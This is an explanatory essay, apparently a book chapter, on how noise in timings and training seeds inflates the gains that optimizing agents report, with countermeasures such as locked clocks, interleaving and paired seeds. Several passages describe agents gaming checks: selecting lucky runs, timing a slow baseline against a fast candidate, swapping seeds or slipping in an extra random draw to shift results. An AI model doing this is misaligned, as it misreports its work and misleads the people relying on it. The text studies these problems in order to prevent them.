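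The false gain is much smaller if the agent compares each edit with the best score so far instead of timing the old version again. Twenty useless edits then give the same false gain as taking the best of twenty runs, which is 1.87 standard deviations according to a table from the University of Washington, or 5.6% here. Hu and Tang use the term lock-in for a related effect, where a lucky score is hard for later changes to beat. Comparing with the best score limits false progress, but it may also make the agent reject real improvements.

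Measurements of actual agents show this problem. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (Zeng, Lan and colleagues, 2026) studied methods that improve an agent by rewriting text it works from, such as its instructions, while the underlying model stays the same. The researchers took eight runs of each of two such methods on command-line tasks. The runs had tried each version once per task, and the researchers tried every version eight more times. The gains grew to between 6.9 and 9.0 percentage points by the runs' own scores, but were between +0.4 and −3.2 points when remeasured. The paper leaves open whether this also happens when agents optimize programs, where extra measurements are often easy to make.

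Hu and Tang found a similar gap when a small language model repeatedly rewrote instructions that were already good. The noise came mainly from having few test questions. With 16 questions, the measured gains on two tasks were 12.5 and 14.1 points, while accuracy on 600 separate questions changed by −2.2 and 0.0 points. With 256 questions, the measured gains were 5.4 and 3.3 points, and the actual gains were 4.3 and 1.8.

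The evidence that such a chain overstates its gains is much stronger than the evidence that it leaves the work worse than when it started. In *PACE*, ZayxShawn (2026) ran loops where no real gain was available, and the loops accepted 13 to 21 changes per run. Between 72% and 100% of these changes brought no improvement in a separate check, and the most fragile agent lost 4.9 points. Hu and Tang also saw losses in their exploratory runs, but when they repeated the experiment with a plan fixed in advance, the loops ended only 0.6 points below their starting point, which is within the error.

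Choosing the best of several noisy runs matters more as a project matures, because the real gains shrink. In the optimization logs that *Rehearse* (2026) analyzes, the average gain from a successful change fell from 3.6% early in a run to 0.3% late in it. With timing noise of 3%, an agent would need to time each version about 800 times for a 0.3% gain to equal two standard errors.

#### Hard limits

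When a limit is hard, a near miss is still a failure. Suppose the program in the running example has to finish within 5.00 seconds because another job starts then. Its running time averages 5.13 seconds, and if it varies as much in use as it did in testing, the program misses the deadline on about 87% of runs. The one run that passed the test is almost no evidence that the next job will start on time.

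Safety limits are often stricter still, because they apply to every run. Jain and Linares trained a controller to dock a spacecraft without entering a sphere with a five-meter radius around the other craft. Their agent could switch on a safety filter that corrects the controller's commands. Without the filter, even well-trained controllers entered the sphere, and a good average distance from the docking point didn't make up for it. A controller that enters the sphere on 20% of runs would almost certainly have at least one clean run in ten, but all ten would be clean only 11% of the time.

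The formula also gives the chance of failure in use for limits like these. If each run has a 1% chance of violating the limit, the chance of at least one violation in 100 runs is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%. A threshold on the average is the wrong test for such limits, even when the agent measures honestly, because code with a true speedup of 2.05 meets a target of 2.0 but would still miss the five-second deadline about one time in eight.

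## Timings and the choice of hardware state

An agent can often influence the noise in timings, because much of the variation comes from the hardware state. It can let the machine cool down, run the program a few times beforehand, or ask the cloud provider for a different machine. None of these steps requires changing the measuring code, and every timing the agent reports will have really occurred. The formula for the best of k runs doesn't account for these steps, because it assumes the agent can only wait for favorable noise.

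### What makes the same program faster or slower

Clock speed affects timings most directly. Processors raise their clock when power and temperature limits allow, and lower it when they don't. *Best Practices When Benchmarking CUDA Applications* (Fiser and Jodłowski, 2019) reports that an Nvidia graphics card's clock fell from 1,575 to 1,410 MHz as the card warmed from 66 to 75 °C under a steady load. The card was at its power limit, and a hotter chip needs more power to run at the same speed, so the clock dropped. A program that spends all its time on arithmetic takes 12% longer at the lower clock.

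The clock can also rise during a session. *What Irregularity Costs* (2026) compares programming languages on a graphics processor. In one session the clock rose from 1,575 to 2,842 MHz, a bigger change than several of the effects the researchers wanted to measure. So the program an agent times second may have an advantage or a disadvantage, depending on whether the chip is still speeding up or already overheating.

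First runs are often slow because the machine has to load things that are already in memory for later runs. Jan's *How we (try to) benchmark GPU kernels accurately* shows a matrix multiplication that took 2,775.5 microseconds on the first call and 22.4 on the second. Most of the first call was spent loading a software library.

On large servers, performance also depends on which processor runs the program. Fiser and Jodłowski used a server with two main processors, each with its own memory. Data moved to the graphics card at 4.5 gigabytes per second when the operating system chose the placement, and at 8.3 when they tied the program to the processor nearest the card. The time the main processor took to start work on the card had a standard deviation of 16% with the default power settings, 3% with steadier clock settings, and 1% once they had fixed the placement too.

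Other users' programs on the same machine can slow a timed run by competing for memory bandwidth, caches, storage and power. The size of the slowdown depends on what those programs are doing, which the agent usually can't see. The agent still sees the measured times, and if it keeps measuring until the load from other programs happens to be low, it will report a time that a later user may rarely get.

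Machines of the same model can also differ in speed. The two sets of H100s in djdumpling's test were about 5% apart on the same code. If an agent can return a slow cloud machine and request another, the best-of-k arithmetic applies to machines as well as to runs.

### How a ratio turns a change of state into a speedup

A target such as "under 5.00 seconds" is easier to meet if the agent times the program while the hardware is in a fast state. A speedup target is easier to meet if the agent times the old program in a slow state and the new one in a fast state. Speedup is the old program's time divided by the new one's, so a slow baseline raises it just as much as a fast candidate does.

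Suppose a program takes 10.00 seconds at 1,500 MHz and its running time is inversely proportional to the clock speed. An agent times it at the end of a long session, when the hot card has slowed to 1,410 MHz, and records 10.64 seconds as the baseline. After a pause, the cooled card runs at 1,575 MHz and the program takes 9.52 seconds. Dividing the first time by the second gives a speedup of 1.12, even though the program is unchanged.

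With the same mismatch, the code with a true speedup of 1.95 would be measured at 2.18. A far smaller mismatch would be enough for it to pass, since a clock just 2.6% higher for the candidate than for the baseline brings the measured speedup to 2.0. Averaging more runs doesn't remove this error, because all the runs share it.

Ordinary selection also raises a reported ratio more if the agent can choose the two timings separately. In the running example, each timing has a standard deviation of about 2.2%. An agent that makes three baseline-candidate pairs and reports the best ratio gets 2.00 on average. If it instead divides the slowest baseline by the fastest candidate, it gets the best of the nine ratios that the same six timings can form, which averages 2.02.

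A mismatch can arise without any selection. *Hardware-Attributed Operator Profiling for PyTorch* (2026) points out that an optimized program often does less arithmetic and so draws less power, which lets the chip run at a higher clock and makes the speedup look larger. Whether this extra gain is false depends on the task's stated conditions. A user who runs the new program on the same kind of chip, with the clock free to vary, will also get the higher clock. But the gain depends partly on the hardware, and it may vanish on a machine with better cooling or a higher power limit.

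The baseline's settings can matter more than noise. In the KernelBench benchmark, language models write kernels, the small programs that run on a graphics processor, and try to make them faster than PyTorch, the standard machine learning library. The original version ran PyTorch in a slow arithmetic mode, although users can turn on a faster one with a single line of code. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) turned on the faster mode in *KernelBench-Verified*. On problems that chain several operations together, this change alone cut GPT-5.5's average speedup from 1.67 to 0.88, which means its kernels were on average slower than PyTorch.

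### The same patches on four types of cloud machine

Even under matched conditions, a speedup can depend on the processor type. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?*, tested this on GSO, SWE-Perf and SWE-fficiency, three benchmarks in which agents speed up real codebases. Each task has a reference patch, the known improvement against which agents are compared. The researchers replayed the reference patches for all 740 tasks three times on each of four types of Google Cloud machine. All four had 64 virtual processors and 256 gigabytes of memory, but the chips came from both Intel and AMD, and Google had introduced them between 2019 and 2025.

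Each benchmark originally admitted tasks under its own rule. GSO generally requires the patch to make every selected test at least 1.2 times as fast. SWE-Perf requires a statistically supported gain of more than 5%. SWE-fficiency requires the time saved to exceed twice the standard deviation of the patched program's running time. Chen and colleagues checked whether the patches still met these rules in all 12 replays.

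| Benchmark | Tasks | Faster than the old code in all 12 replays | Met the benchmark's own rule in all 12 replays | Median change in running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSO | 102 | 91 | 39 | −54% |
| SWE-Perf | 140 | 48 | 11 | −0.03% |
| SWE-fficiency | 498 | 470 | 411 | −56% |

SWE-Perf did worst although its timings were the steadiest. Its typical standard deviation across the 12 replays was 1.4 percentage points of running time, compared with 3.8 for GSO and 2.4 for SWE-fficiency. The median gain from its patches was only 0.03%, so even slight variation decided whether a patch looked faster or slower.

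GSO's result comes from its threshold. Most of its patches made the code faster every time, but more than half of those fell short of the required speedup on at least one test in at least one replay. A patch had to pass all 12 replays. If the replays were independent and a patch met the rule in 95% of them, it would pass all 12 only 54% of the time. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their criterion may undercount usable tasks, so the 63 patches outside the 39 that passed are not necessarily bad.

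The GSO figures also suggest that the running example understates the noise. A 54% cut in runtime is a speedup of about 2.2, so a standard deviation of 3.8 percentage points in runtime corresponds to roughly 0.18 in the speedup, three times the 0.06 assumed so far. With that much variation, code with a true speedup of 1.95 would reach 2.0 on about 39% of single measurements instead of 20%.

The tasks don't name a processor, so an agent could try its patch on all four types and report the best result without breaking any stated rule, though nobody in this study picked a favorable machine. *SWE-Opt* (2026), a newer benchmark, accepts only effects larger than a noise threshold based on variation both within and between containers (isolated copies of the software environment).

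### Countermeasures and what each removes

#### Locked clocks

Locking the clock at a speed the card can sustain removes the effects of boost and heat. When Fiser and Jodłowski locked their card, the standard deviation of a kernel's timings fell from 3.67% to 0.39%. Averaging would need almost 90 times as many runs to achieve the same reduction. The kernel's running time also rose from 4.27 to 5.05 milliseconds. *SOL-ExecBench* (Lin, Modi and colleagues, 2026), Nvidia's benchmark of 235 kernel problems, locks its B200 processors at 1,500 MHz.

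A very low lock creates a different problem. Slowing the processor's clock doesn't slow its memory to match, so two programs that depend differently on memory won't slow down equally. *Instruction-Aware Transfer of GPU Implementation Crossovers* (2026) reports that Nvidia's profiling tool by default holds the GB200's clock at about 53% of its top speed, which makes the same kernels 1.82 to 1.84 times slower. Suppose the old program needs 10 milliseconds of pure arithmetic, and the new one needs 3.13 milliseconds of arithmetic plus 2 of waiting for memory. At full speed the speedup is 1.95. At 53% of the clock, the arithmetic takes almost twice as long but the waiting stays the same, so the speedup rises to 2.39.

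The locked clock speed should therefore be close to the speed the card will hold in real use. The PyTorch profiling paper describes a tool that finds this speed. It runs heavy matrix multiplications for a second to warm the card, records the clock speed for about another second and a half, and locks the clock at the median.

Providers of rented hardware may not let users lock the clock speed. *Approximating Softmax in Pretrained LLMs* (2026) describes an attempt to lock it on a rented B200, but the system refused. The paper instead gives clock speed readings taken after each timing window, which let a reader see the variation but don't remove it.

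Timings can also vary when the processor's clock is steady. In *Edge-Inference Governors Need Memory-Clock State* (2026), researchers raised the memory clock on a small device while the processor's clock stayed constant and its temperature changed by one degree. Kernel timings split into a fast group and a slow group, the average time rose by 12.4%, and the standard deviation grew from 4.7 to 57 microseconds.

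#### Warm-up and cache clearing

Untimed warm-up runs keep the time spent loading libraries and preparing code out of the measurement. The number of runs is a matter of judgment and varies widely. KernelBench-Verified uses three, SOL-ExecBench uses ten, and *ThunderKittens 2.0* (Sul and Ré, 2026) used 500 for its comparison with Nvidia's own library. *KernelFoundry* (2026) instead sets a minimum total warm-up time, so fast kernels get more runs than slow ones. This seems a better way to warm the card, since three runs of a one-millisecond kernel can load a library but can't bring a cold card to its working temperature.

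Both the reference and the candidate need to be timed under the same conditions. In a post on the Wafer company blog, Arellano timed a reference kernel at 16.39 microseconds, then loaded and timed a new kernel. Loading it had moved the process to another processor core, and the new kernel took 23.64 microseconds at first but 18.45 after ten warm-up runs. This order makes the candidate look slower, but it is just as easy to make the reference look slower. If an agent averages ten calls of Jan's matrix multiplication, including the slow first one, it gets a baseline of 298 microseconds. If it then warms up the unchanged function and times it again at 22.4 microseconds, it gets an apparent speedup of more than 13 times. An agent can make this error while improving its method, by adding a warm-up halfway through a project without timing the baseline again.

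Warm-up can leave behind data that speeds up the next run. To prevent this, Lin and colleagues clear the cache before every timed run by overwriting a 256-megabyte block of the processor's memory, and they give each run fresh copies of its inputs. Every run then starts in the same state, with a cold cache, so a program that normally finds its data in the cache will be faster in use than in the test.

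#### Exclusive machines

Exclusive use of a machine removes the load from other users and from the agent's own background jobs. SOL-ExecBench runs only one benchmark at a time on each graphics processor. The test program in *What Irregularity Costs* does not start if another process is using much of the processor's memory. In a shared data center, a job with exclusive use of one processor may still share storage and the network with other jobs.

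#### Interleaved runs and paired differences

If all the baselines run before all the candidates, any drift in the machine can appear as a difference between the programs. Interleaving the runs gives both programs a similar share of fast and slow conditions. *What Irregularity Costs* also rotates which program goes first in each round, because a program that always ran second would inherit the heat and cache contents left by the other. It then compares the first and second halves of each program's timings to check that the procedure worked.

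Interleaving also lets the agent compare runs in pairs, by dividing each baseline time by the candidate time next to it and averaging the ratios. Suppose each timing has a standard deviation of 3%, made up of a slow drift of 2.8% that neighboring runs share and an independent error of 1% in each run. If the agent takes the two timings at unrelated moments, their difference has a standard deviation of 4.2%. If it takes them back to back, the drift cancels and the standard deviation falls to 1.4%. Without pairing, the agent would need about nine times as many runs for the same precision.

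Lin and colleagues' system reports a kernel's time in milliseconds and later computes the speedup from a stored baseline, rather than interleaving runs of the two, so it depends on the locked clock to keep sessions comparable. The stored baselines are the fastest valid kernels from a search by many agents. If a baseline's stored time is the one that won the search, noise probably made it a little faster than the kernel's typical time, and the speedups of honest candidates will look slightly smaller than they are.

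#### A second machine

The only way to tell whether a result depends on a particular machine is to repeat the timings on another one. Repeating them on a second machine of the same model tests whether the first unit was unusually favorable. Repeating them on a different type of processor tests whether the improvement carries over to other hardware. The person requesting the patch should state this stricter requirement beforehand, since they may only need the patch to work on one kind of chip.

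*AccelOpt* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), an agent system that optimizes kernels for Amazon's Trainium chips, combines several of these steps. It periodically rotates the cores that do the timing, because performance fluctuates after long use. It times each kernel in up to ten rounds, each with two warm-up runs and ten timed runs, and keeps the first round that is consistent enough, or the most consistent one if none is.

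Choosing the most consistent round is much safer than choosing the fastest. With normally distributed noise, a round's average is independent of its spread, so this choice doesn't bias the result. If interference causes occasional slow runs, the consistent rounds tend to be the fast ones, but this favors the old and new kernels alike. The system then keeps the kernels with the lowest measured times, so the winner's reported time still needs a fresh measurement.

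### Minimum, median or mean

Even with these precautions, the agent has to reduce several timings to one number. If interference can only add time, the minimum is a good choice, because more runs bring it closer to the program's undisturbed running time. The agent has to take the minimum for each program separately and then divide one minimum by the other. Taking the highest of several ratios is best-of-k, because a slow baseline run also raises the ratio.

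The argument fails if the machine has occasional fast states. Suppose each run independently has a 10% chance of falling in a state that makes programs 5% faster. An agent times the old version three times and the new version 30 times, then compares the minimum times. The old version has a 27% chance of at least one run in the fast state, and the new version has a 96% chance. If the two versions are equally fast, there is a 70% chance that the new one will appear 5% faster. With ten runs of each, the chance of this false gain falls to 23%, and a false loss is equally likely.

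Someone who pays for computing time pays for the slow runs too, so the mean is closest to what they will experience. It also matches the definition of the true value as an average. However, a single very slow run can distort it, as the cold first call did in the matrix multiplication example. Such a run has little effect on the median, but the median is less precise when the noise is normally distributed, with a standard error 16% larger than the mean's for three runs and about 25% larger for many. If timings fall into a fast group and a slow group of similar size, the median can also jump from one group to the other.

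#### The LoRA speedrun

In July 2026, vineeth98, a developer posting on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, publicly worked through these choices for a small contest they had set up. The contest is a speedrun for LoRA, a way to adapt a language model by training only a small set of added weights. On the main track, contestants train a small model to score 57% on a set of math problems using one graphics processor, and the fastest training run wins. Before a record counts, vineeth98 re-runs it three times with new random seeds on identical hardware and takes the mean time. Each version of the code gets only one such check, so contestants can't keep resubmitting it until they get a lucky set of runs.

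A commenter asked whether the official time was the median of the three runs or the fastest. vineeth98 replied that it was the mean, but that one slow run had distorted the mean on the second track. Two baseline runs there had taken about 525 seconds, while the third took 953 because loading the model and data stalled on a disk volume that was not yet warm. This brought the mean to 11 minutes 8 seconds. vineeth98 argued that shared storage could only slow a run down, and introduced a rule that the organizer would drop and replace any run that took more than 1.5 times the batch's median and had normal accuracy. The baseline became 8 minutes 45 seconds.

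The commenter raised three objections. First, a batch with a stall now got an extra draw because of its result. Second, if noise could only slow runs down, the minimum was the right figure, and if noise could also speed them up, dropping only slow runs would bias the times downward. Third, the rule would fail if two of the three runs stalled, because the median would then be a stalled run. With times of 525, 953 and 953 seconds, for example, the cutoff would be 1,430 seconds, so all three runs would count and the mean would be 13 minutes 30 seconds.

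vineeth98 accepted most of this and gave a counterexample to the claim that noise only slows runs. The main track's baseline runs had taken 727, 727 and 696 seconds, so one run had finished about 4% faster than the other two. vineeth98 withdrew the rule and had the system load the model and data before the clock started. The official time would be the plain mean of three warm runs. The second track's baseline stayed at 8:45, because its two clean runs had taken 523 and 527 seconds.

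The 696-second run is weaker evidence than both sides took it to be. Three runs are too few to tell whether one was unusually fast or two were slightly slow, and if noise only ever added time, the 696-second run would be the one least affected by it. The bias from the dropped rule was probably also small. vineeth98 put the normal spread at 2–5%, so a cutoff 50% above the median would almost never remove a run that hadn't stalled. Preloading was still the better solution, because it removed the cause of the stall and nobody had to decide which runs to count.

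#### When two records are a tie

Remaining gaps smaller than the normal spread would count as ties. The commenter replied that the tie band should depend on the uncertainty of the gap between two records instead of the spread of single runs. If single runs have a standard deviation of 5%, a mean of three has a standard error of 2.9%, and the difference between two such means has a standard error of 5% times √(2/3), or about 4%. That is roughly 20 seconds at 525 seconds, so the commenter proposed treating any two entries within that margin as tied.

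The formula is right, but 4% is only one standard error of the gap. Two entries with the same true time would differ by more than that about 32% of the time. They would differ by more than about twice that, 8% or 42 seconds, only 5% of the time.

The result depends heavily on the 5% figure, which was the top of a rough range. The times of 727, 727 and 696 seconds have a standard deviation of 2.5%. With that value, the 95% band would be about 4%, or 21 seconds, which is almost exactly what the commenter proposed. But three runs are too few to estimate the spread reliably, and the commenter also recommended measuring the spread of clean runs properly once.

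Even a correct band can produce an inconsistent ranking. With a band of 20 seconds, an entry at 500 seconds ties with one at 515, and the one at 515 ties with one at 530, but the one at 500 beats the one at 530.

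## Choosing a lucky training seed

A lucky training run produces a model with a low loss that the person can keep using, whereas a program that gets a lucky timing is no faster the next time it runs. Picking the best of several seeds can therefore be a real improvement if the person wants the model, but it is selection on noise if they want the recipe that produced it.

### What a seed changes

A program's random numbers come from a formula, and the seed sets where the formula starts, so the same seed gives the same sequence. Training uses this sequence to set the initial weights and the data order, and some recipes also use it for dropout, which switches off a random part of the network at each step. A new seed changes all of these without changing the method. Two runs that differ only in their seed make different adjustments from the first step and end with different models, whose losses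 are close but rarely equal.

The developer Giles Thomas measured the effect in *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 32i* (2026) by training a model with 163 million weights three times with the same code. The loss on a test set was 3.692 with seed 42, 3.673 with seed 22 and 3.654 with seed 67, a standard deviation of 0.019. Thomas had earlier tested several changes to the training recipe, with one run each. Gradient clipping, which limits the size of each update to the weights, had lowered the loss by 0.014, and adding bias terms to the attention layers had lowered it by 0.023. Switching from seed 42 to seed 67 lowered it by 0.038.

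Thomas then varied the initial weights and the randomness during training separately, and concluded that most of the noise came from the initial weights. The evidence for this is thin. The losses have a standard deviation of 0.0085 when only the initial weights change and 0.0061 when only the later randomness changes, and three runs of each are too few to tell these apart. (Thomas's own figures for the two are higher because the calculation leaves out a division by the number of runs.)

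*Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) made the same comparison on a model with 300 million weights, with five runs of each kind. The standard deviation was 0.0076 when only the initial weights changed, 0.0072 when only the data order changed, and 0.0082 when both did. If the two effects were independent, they would combine to about 0.0105. The measured 0.0082 fits earlier findings that even a small disturbance early in training produces most of the variation, so a second disturbance adds little.

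### Autoresearch and seed 137

In March 2026, Karpathy released autoresearch, the keep-if-better loop that Shin later adapted for economics. In the original, the file the agent may edit contains the model, the optimizer and the training loop. Adlrocha's *Auto-research* describes how the agent trains for exactly five minutes after each change and then measures the validation loss in bits per byte, the number of bits the model needs to encode each byte of unseen text. Each change gets one run, so the agent can try twelve changes an hour, or about a hundred overnight.

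Karpathy published a plot of the improvements kept in one session. In a Hacker News discussion, a commenter pointed out that the last one was labeled "random seed 42 -> 137". Karpathy had argued in the same discussion that autoresearch goes well beyond tuning settings, since the agent "can modify code arbitrarily". This freedom also let the agent change the seed, which was set in the file it could edit.

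The agent broke no rule by changing the seed, and the loop's rule required it to keep the change. If the old result was an ordinary draw, a new seed beats it half the time, and by 1.13 standard deviations on average when it does. The chance is lower if the old result was already lucky. For example, a new seed beats a result one standard deviation better than average only 16% of the time. But the loop doesn't limit how many seeds an agent may try.

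In a later session, Karpathy noted that seed 137 "didn't help here", that another earlier gain had not reproduced either, and that "these things are fragile". That session had begun by adopting earlier improvements, including a smaller batch size and a deeper network. Seed 137 gives different initial weights in a different network, so using it again was a new random draw. The original script may really have trained a slightly better model with seed 137 than with seed 42, but any advantage was specific to that seed with that code.

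Other gains from the loop did carry over. adlrocha reports that the agent's accumulated changes cut the time to match GPT-2 with nanochat, Karpathy's small training framework, from 2.02 hours to 1.80. The loop ran each change only once, so its results could not distinguish these changes from the seed change.

A few repeated runs at the start would have shown how large a gain had to be to exceed the noise. In another autoresearch session, described on the site The New Guard, the agent ran about 60 experiments that scored within 0.005 bits per byte of its baseline before it tested the same settings with different seeds. At five minutes each, those experiments took about five hours, while five baseline runs would have taken 25 minutes.

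Moving the seed into a file the agent can't edit would block this change, but the agent can get the same effect in other ways. For example, it can add a line that draws one unused random number before the program creates the model. That line looks harmless in a code review, but it shifts every later random number and so changes all the initial weights. Many ordinary edits also change the random numbers as a side effect, so even with a locked seed, each useless edit can have the same effect as a new seed.

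### How much the seed matters

David Picard made the same point about human researchers in *Torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, warning that they may search for a lucky seed without knowing it, just by adjusting their model. To see how much such a search could gain, Picard trained a small image classifier with 10,000 seeds, for 30 seconds each, on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes. Accuracy averaged 90.02%, with a standard deviation of 0.23 points, and ranged from 89.01% to 90.83%.

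The luckiest seed was 0.81 points above the average, after 83 hours of computing. In a second experiment, Picard used 500 seeds and trained for a minute instead of 30 seconds. The average rose to 90.70%, so doubling the training time gained nearly as much as picking the best of 10,000 seeds. The standard deviation was still 0.20 points, and it did not shrink after the accuracy leveled off. On ImageNet, a much larger image collection, starting from pretrained networks reduced the standard deviation to about 0.1 points, and the best and worst of 50 seeds differed by about half a point.

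Recent measurements for language models vary more widely. *Three-Phase Transformer* (2026) trained a very small model from five different sets of initial weights. *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) trained a larger one with five seeds. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) also gave each of its three runs a different sample of training text. *SPICE* (2026), a paper on training across many machines, cites results from a related study with four seeds. The table lists these with the measurements already described, including ten runs of a nanoGPT speedrun record.

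| Source | Weights in the model | Runs | Standard deviation of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Three-Phase Transformer* | 5.5 million | 5 | 0.003 |
| *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* | 50 million | 5 | 0.0027 |
| Timed speedrun record | 124 million | 10 | 0.0014 |
| Study cited in *SPICE* | 134 million | 4 | up to 0.011 |
| Thomas | 163 million | 3 | 0.019 |
| *Pre-training under infinite compute* | 300 million | 5 | 0.0082 |
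| *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* | 1.5 billion | 3 | 0.0002 to 0.0032 |

The figures differ by a factor of almost a hundred and show no clear trend with size. They depend heavily on the training settings. In *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, the lowest value came from the smallest batch size and the highest from the largest, although three runs give only a rough estimate. *Straight to Zero* (2025) found very little variation between seeds in a model with 111 million weights, except at the highest learning rate with no decay, where the loss sometimes jumped during training and the model did not always recover. An agent therefore can't use a noise figure from another training recipe, and it may have to measure again after a large change to its own.

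Noise is often larger in fine-tuning, when developers adapt a finished model to a narrower task. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated one fine-tuning recipe with different seeds and tested the results on a benchmark of 1,000 questions. The choice of questions gives a benchmark of that size a sampling error of about 3.4 percentage points either way, and the variation between training runs was about twice as large. The researchers had been comparing recipes on one run each, and acknowledge that they had assumed the noise was zero.

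Many researchers still report a single seed because repeated training takes a lot of computing time. *SPICE* does so openly and uses the computing time to tune settings instead. Tuning on single runs also selects for luck, because the best-scoring setting owes part of its score to chance. For models too large to train twice, *Signal and Noise* (2025) proposes replacing the variation between seeds with the variation among the last saved versions of the model from a single run. This takes almost no extra computing, but the saved versions share one set of initial weights, so their variation can't directly measure how lucky those weights were.

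### What agents found out about the noise

In Prime Intellect's August 2026 study, agents worked alone on the steps track of the speedrun. Their instructions included a slightly high estimate of the seed noise. In 62 of about 100 runs, the agent measured the noise itself instead of trusting the estimate. These runs were concentrated near the top of the results.

An agent that relies on an estimate of the standard deviation that is 25% too high will do 56% more runs than necessary, because the number of runs needed for a given precision grows with the square of the standard deviation. It may also reject small gains that are real.

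In 42 runs, the agent also discovered the smaller variation that remains when the seed stays the same. This variation occurs because a computer rounds after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and a graphics processor doesn't always add them in the same order. The effect depends on which operations the code uses and can be absent. When Thomas reran the baseline with seed 42 more than a month later on a different machine, the new model's weights were bit-for-bit identical to the old ones.

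Prime Intellect also reports that stronger models tested borderline results on three seeds and used eight only when their own noise estimates justified the extra runs. Weaker models rejected whole families of ideas after one seed. Measuring noise probably helps, but it may not explain the stronger models' better results, since more capable models may simply be better at both measuring noise and improving optimizers.

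Knowing the size of the noise could also help an agent cheat, since it could work out how many seeds it would need to try to get a lucky pass. That knowledge was little help in this study because the acceptance runs used fixed seeds that the agent could not change.

A developer can also build the noise check into the agent's system. Jain and Linares's system tests a promising change on one new seed, and on a second only if the first result is inconclusive. It also drops any repeat whose best training loss is more than twice that of the original run, to exclude runs slowed by competition for the machine. This filter removes only bad results, so it could hide the fact that a recipe sometimes fails badly. Publishing the number of dropped runs with the average would let readers check for that.

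### Comparing two recipes on a shared seed

The rounding noise is much smaller than the noise between seeds, so the agents that discovered it trained the old and new recipes on the same seed, which let them detect smaller differences with the same compute. Several rebuilt their testing procedure around same-seed comparisons.

The method works like the paired timings in the previous section. If a seed is lucky for both recipes, subtracting one loss from the other removes the shared luck. Let σ be the standard deviation of a single run and ρ the correlation between the two recipes' losses on the same seed. The difference between two runs then has a standard deviation of

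σ √(2(1 − ρ))

The correlation ρ is zero when the recipes run on separate seeds. Suppose σ is 0.0014, as in the timed speedrun record, and an agent wants to detect an improvement of 0.001, which is worth about eight training steps there. For the improvement to equal two standard errors, the agent needs 16 runs of each recipe on separate seeds, or two of each on shared seeds with a correlation of 0.9.

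*Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tests whether models with three billion weights improve if they are trained briefly on an artificial language before the real text. Without this step, three seeds had average scores of 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 on a set of tasks. On the same seeds, the step added 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points. If someone had compared a run with the step to a run without it on a different seed, the apparent gain could have been anywhere from 1.4 to 2.2 points.

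On BLiMP, a test of grammar, the effect of the extra step ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points across the three seeds, so comparing the two recipes on a single shared seed could have given the wrong sign. Sharing a seed removes only the luck that affects both recipes equally. Some seeds suit one recipe better than the other, and averaging out that difference takes more seeds.

Pairing can also fail because the two programs use their random numbers differently. When Thomas added bias terms to the attention layers, the program had more values to initialize, so the same seed gave different weights elsewhere in the network. The agent in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* had a similar problem when its fallback code drew different random numbers than the saved baseline had used. One remedy is to set the seed again after creating the model, so that the later randomness matches. Another is to create the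 old weights first, in the same order, and then the new ones.

Even with identical initial weights and data, a large change to the recipe can alter training so much that the two losses may be nearly uncorrelated. The comparison is still fair, but sharing a seed barely reduces its noise. An agent can check for this by running both recipes on several shared seeds. If the differences in loss vary about as much as they would with separate seeds, the correlation ρ is close to zero, and the agent should plan for the larger number of runs.

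An agent that has kept dozens of edits because they scored well on seed 42 has a recipe partly fitted to that seed. Testing on seed 42 therefore overstates the recipe's improvement over the original baseline and favors the recipe over new ideas. Both comparisons need seeds the agent has not used to choose edits.

### One model or a recipe

In the notation f(work, s), whether the training seed counts as noise depends on what the person wants. If they want a training recipe, the recipe is the work, the seed is part of s, and the true value F is an average over seeds. If they want one trained model, that model is the work. Its seed is already fixed, so the remaining noise comes from the data used to test it.

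Suppose a training recipe reaches a loss of 3.281 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.0014, and the target is 3.28. A single run passes about 24% of the time. With ten seeds, the chance that at least one passes is 93%, and the best loss averages 3.2788. If the task is to produce a model with a loss below 3.28, the agent can legitimately train ten and deliver the best. But if the task is to produce a recipe that reaches 3.28, the agent has failed, because about three out of four runs with new seeds will miss the target. If the task also limits the amount of training, all ten runs should count toward the limit.

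Picking the best model helps only if its lead holds on new data, which varies by task. *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* reports a standard deviation in loss between seeds of 0.00270, or 0.00267 after subtracting the estimated noise from the finite validation set, so nearly all of the variation came from real differences between the models. The best of ten such models should have a loss about 0.004 below average on new text of the same kind.

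Picard's image classifiers may be different. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images. Suppose two of these models have the same true accuracy, but each is right on 4% of the images where the other is wrong, measured as a share of the whole test set. The choice of test images alone would then make their scores vary with a standard deviation of 0.20 points, which is the spread Picard measured in the longer runs. The 4% is assumed, but it is plausible for models that are about 90% accurate. If it is right, the luckiest seed produced a model that was no better on new images.

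The agent needs separate data for choosing the model and for reporting its score. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) studies research agents that reuse one validation set for both. In principle, such an agent can fit that set closely without getting better on new data, although heavily reused benchmarks have often stayed informative in practice. Testing the chosen model on separate data shows whether it actually improved.

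*We need to talk about random seeds* (2022) takes the opposing view that the seed is a setting like any other, and that researchers should optimize it because leaving it unoptimized underestimates what the architecture can do. This is a good argument about the best model someone can get from an architecture, but it doesn't extend to training recipes. A good learning rate usually still helps after someone changes the seed or adds a little data, while a good seed stops helping as soon as anything else changes.

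Instead of picking one of ten trained models, an agent can average the predictions of all ten, which is called ensembling. *Pre-training under infinite compute* found that varying either the initial weights or the data order provides most of the benefit. However, the person using the ensemble has to run all ten models for every prediction.

#### A seed written into the script

The distinction is harder to apply when the agent delivers a training script that contains the line "seed = 137" and reaches 3.279 every time. Thomas's identical rerun shows this can happen. The agent could argue that the seed is part of the recipe and that the recipe always meets the target.

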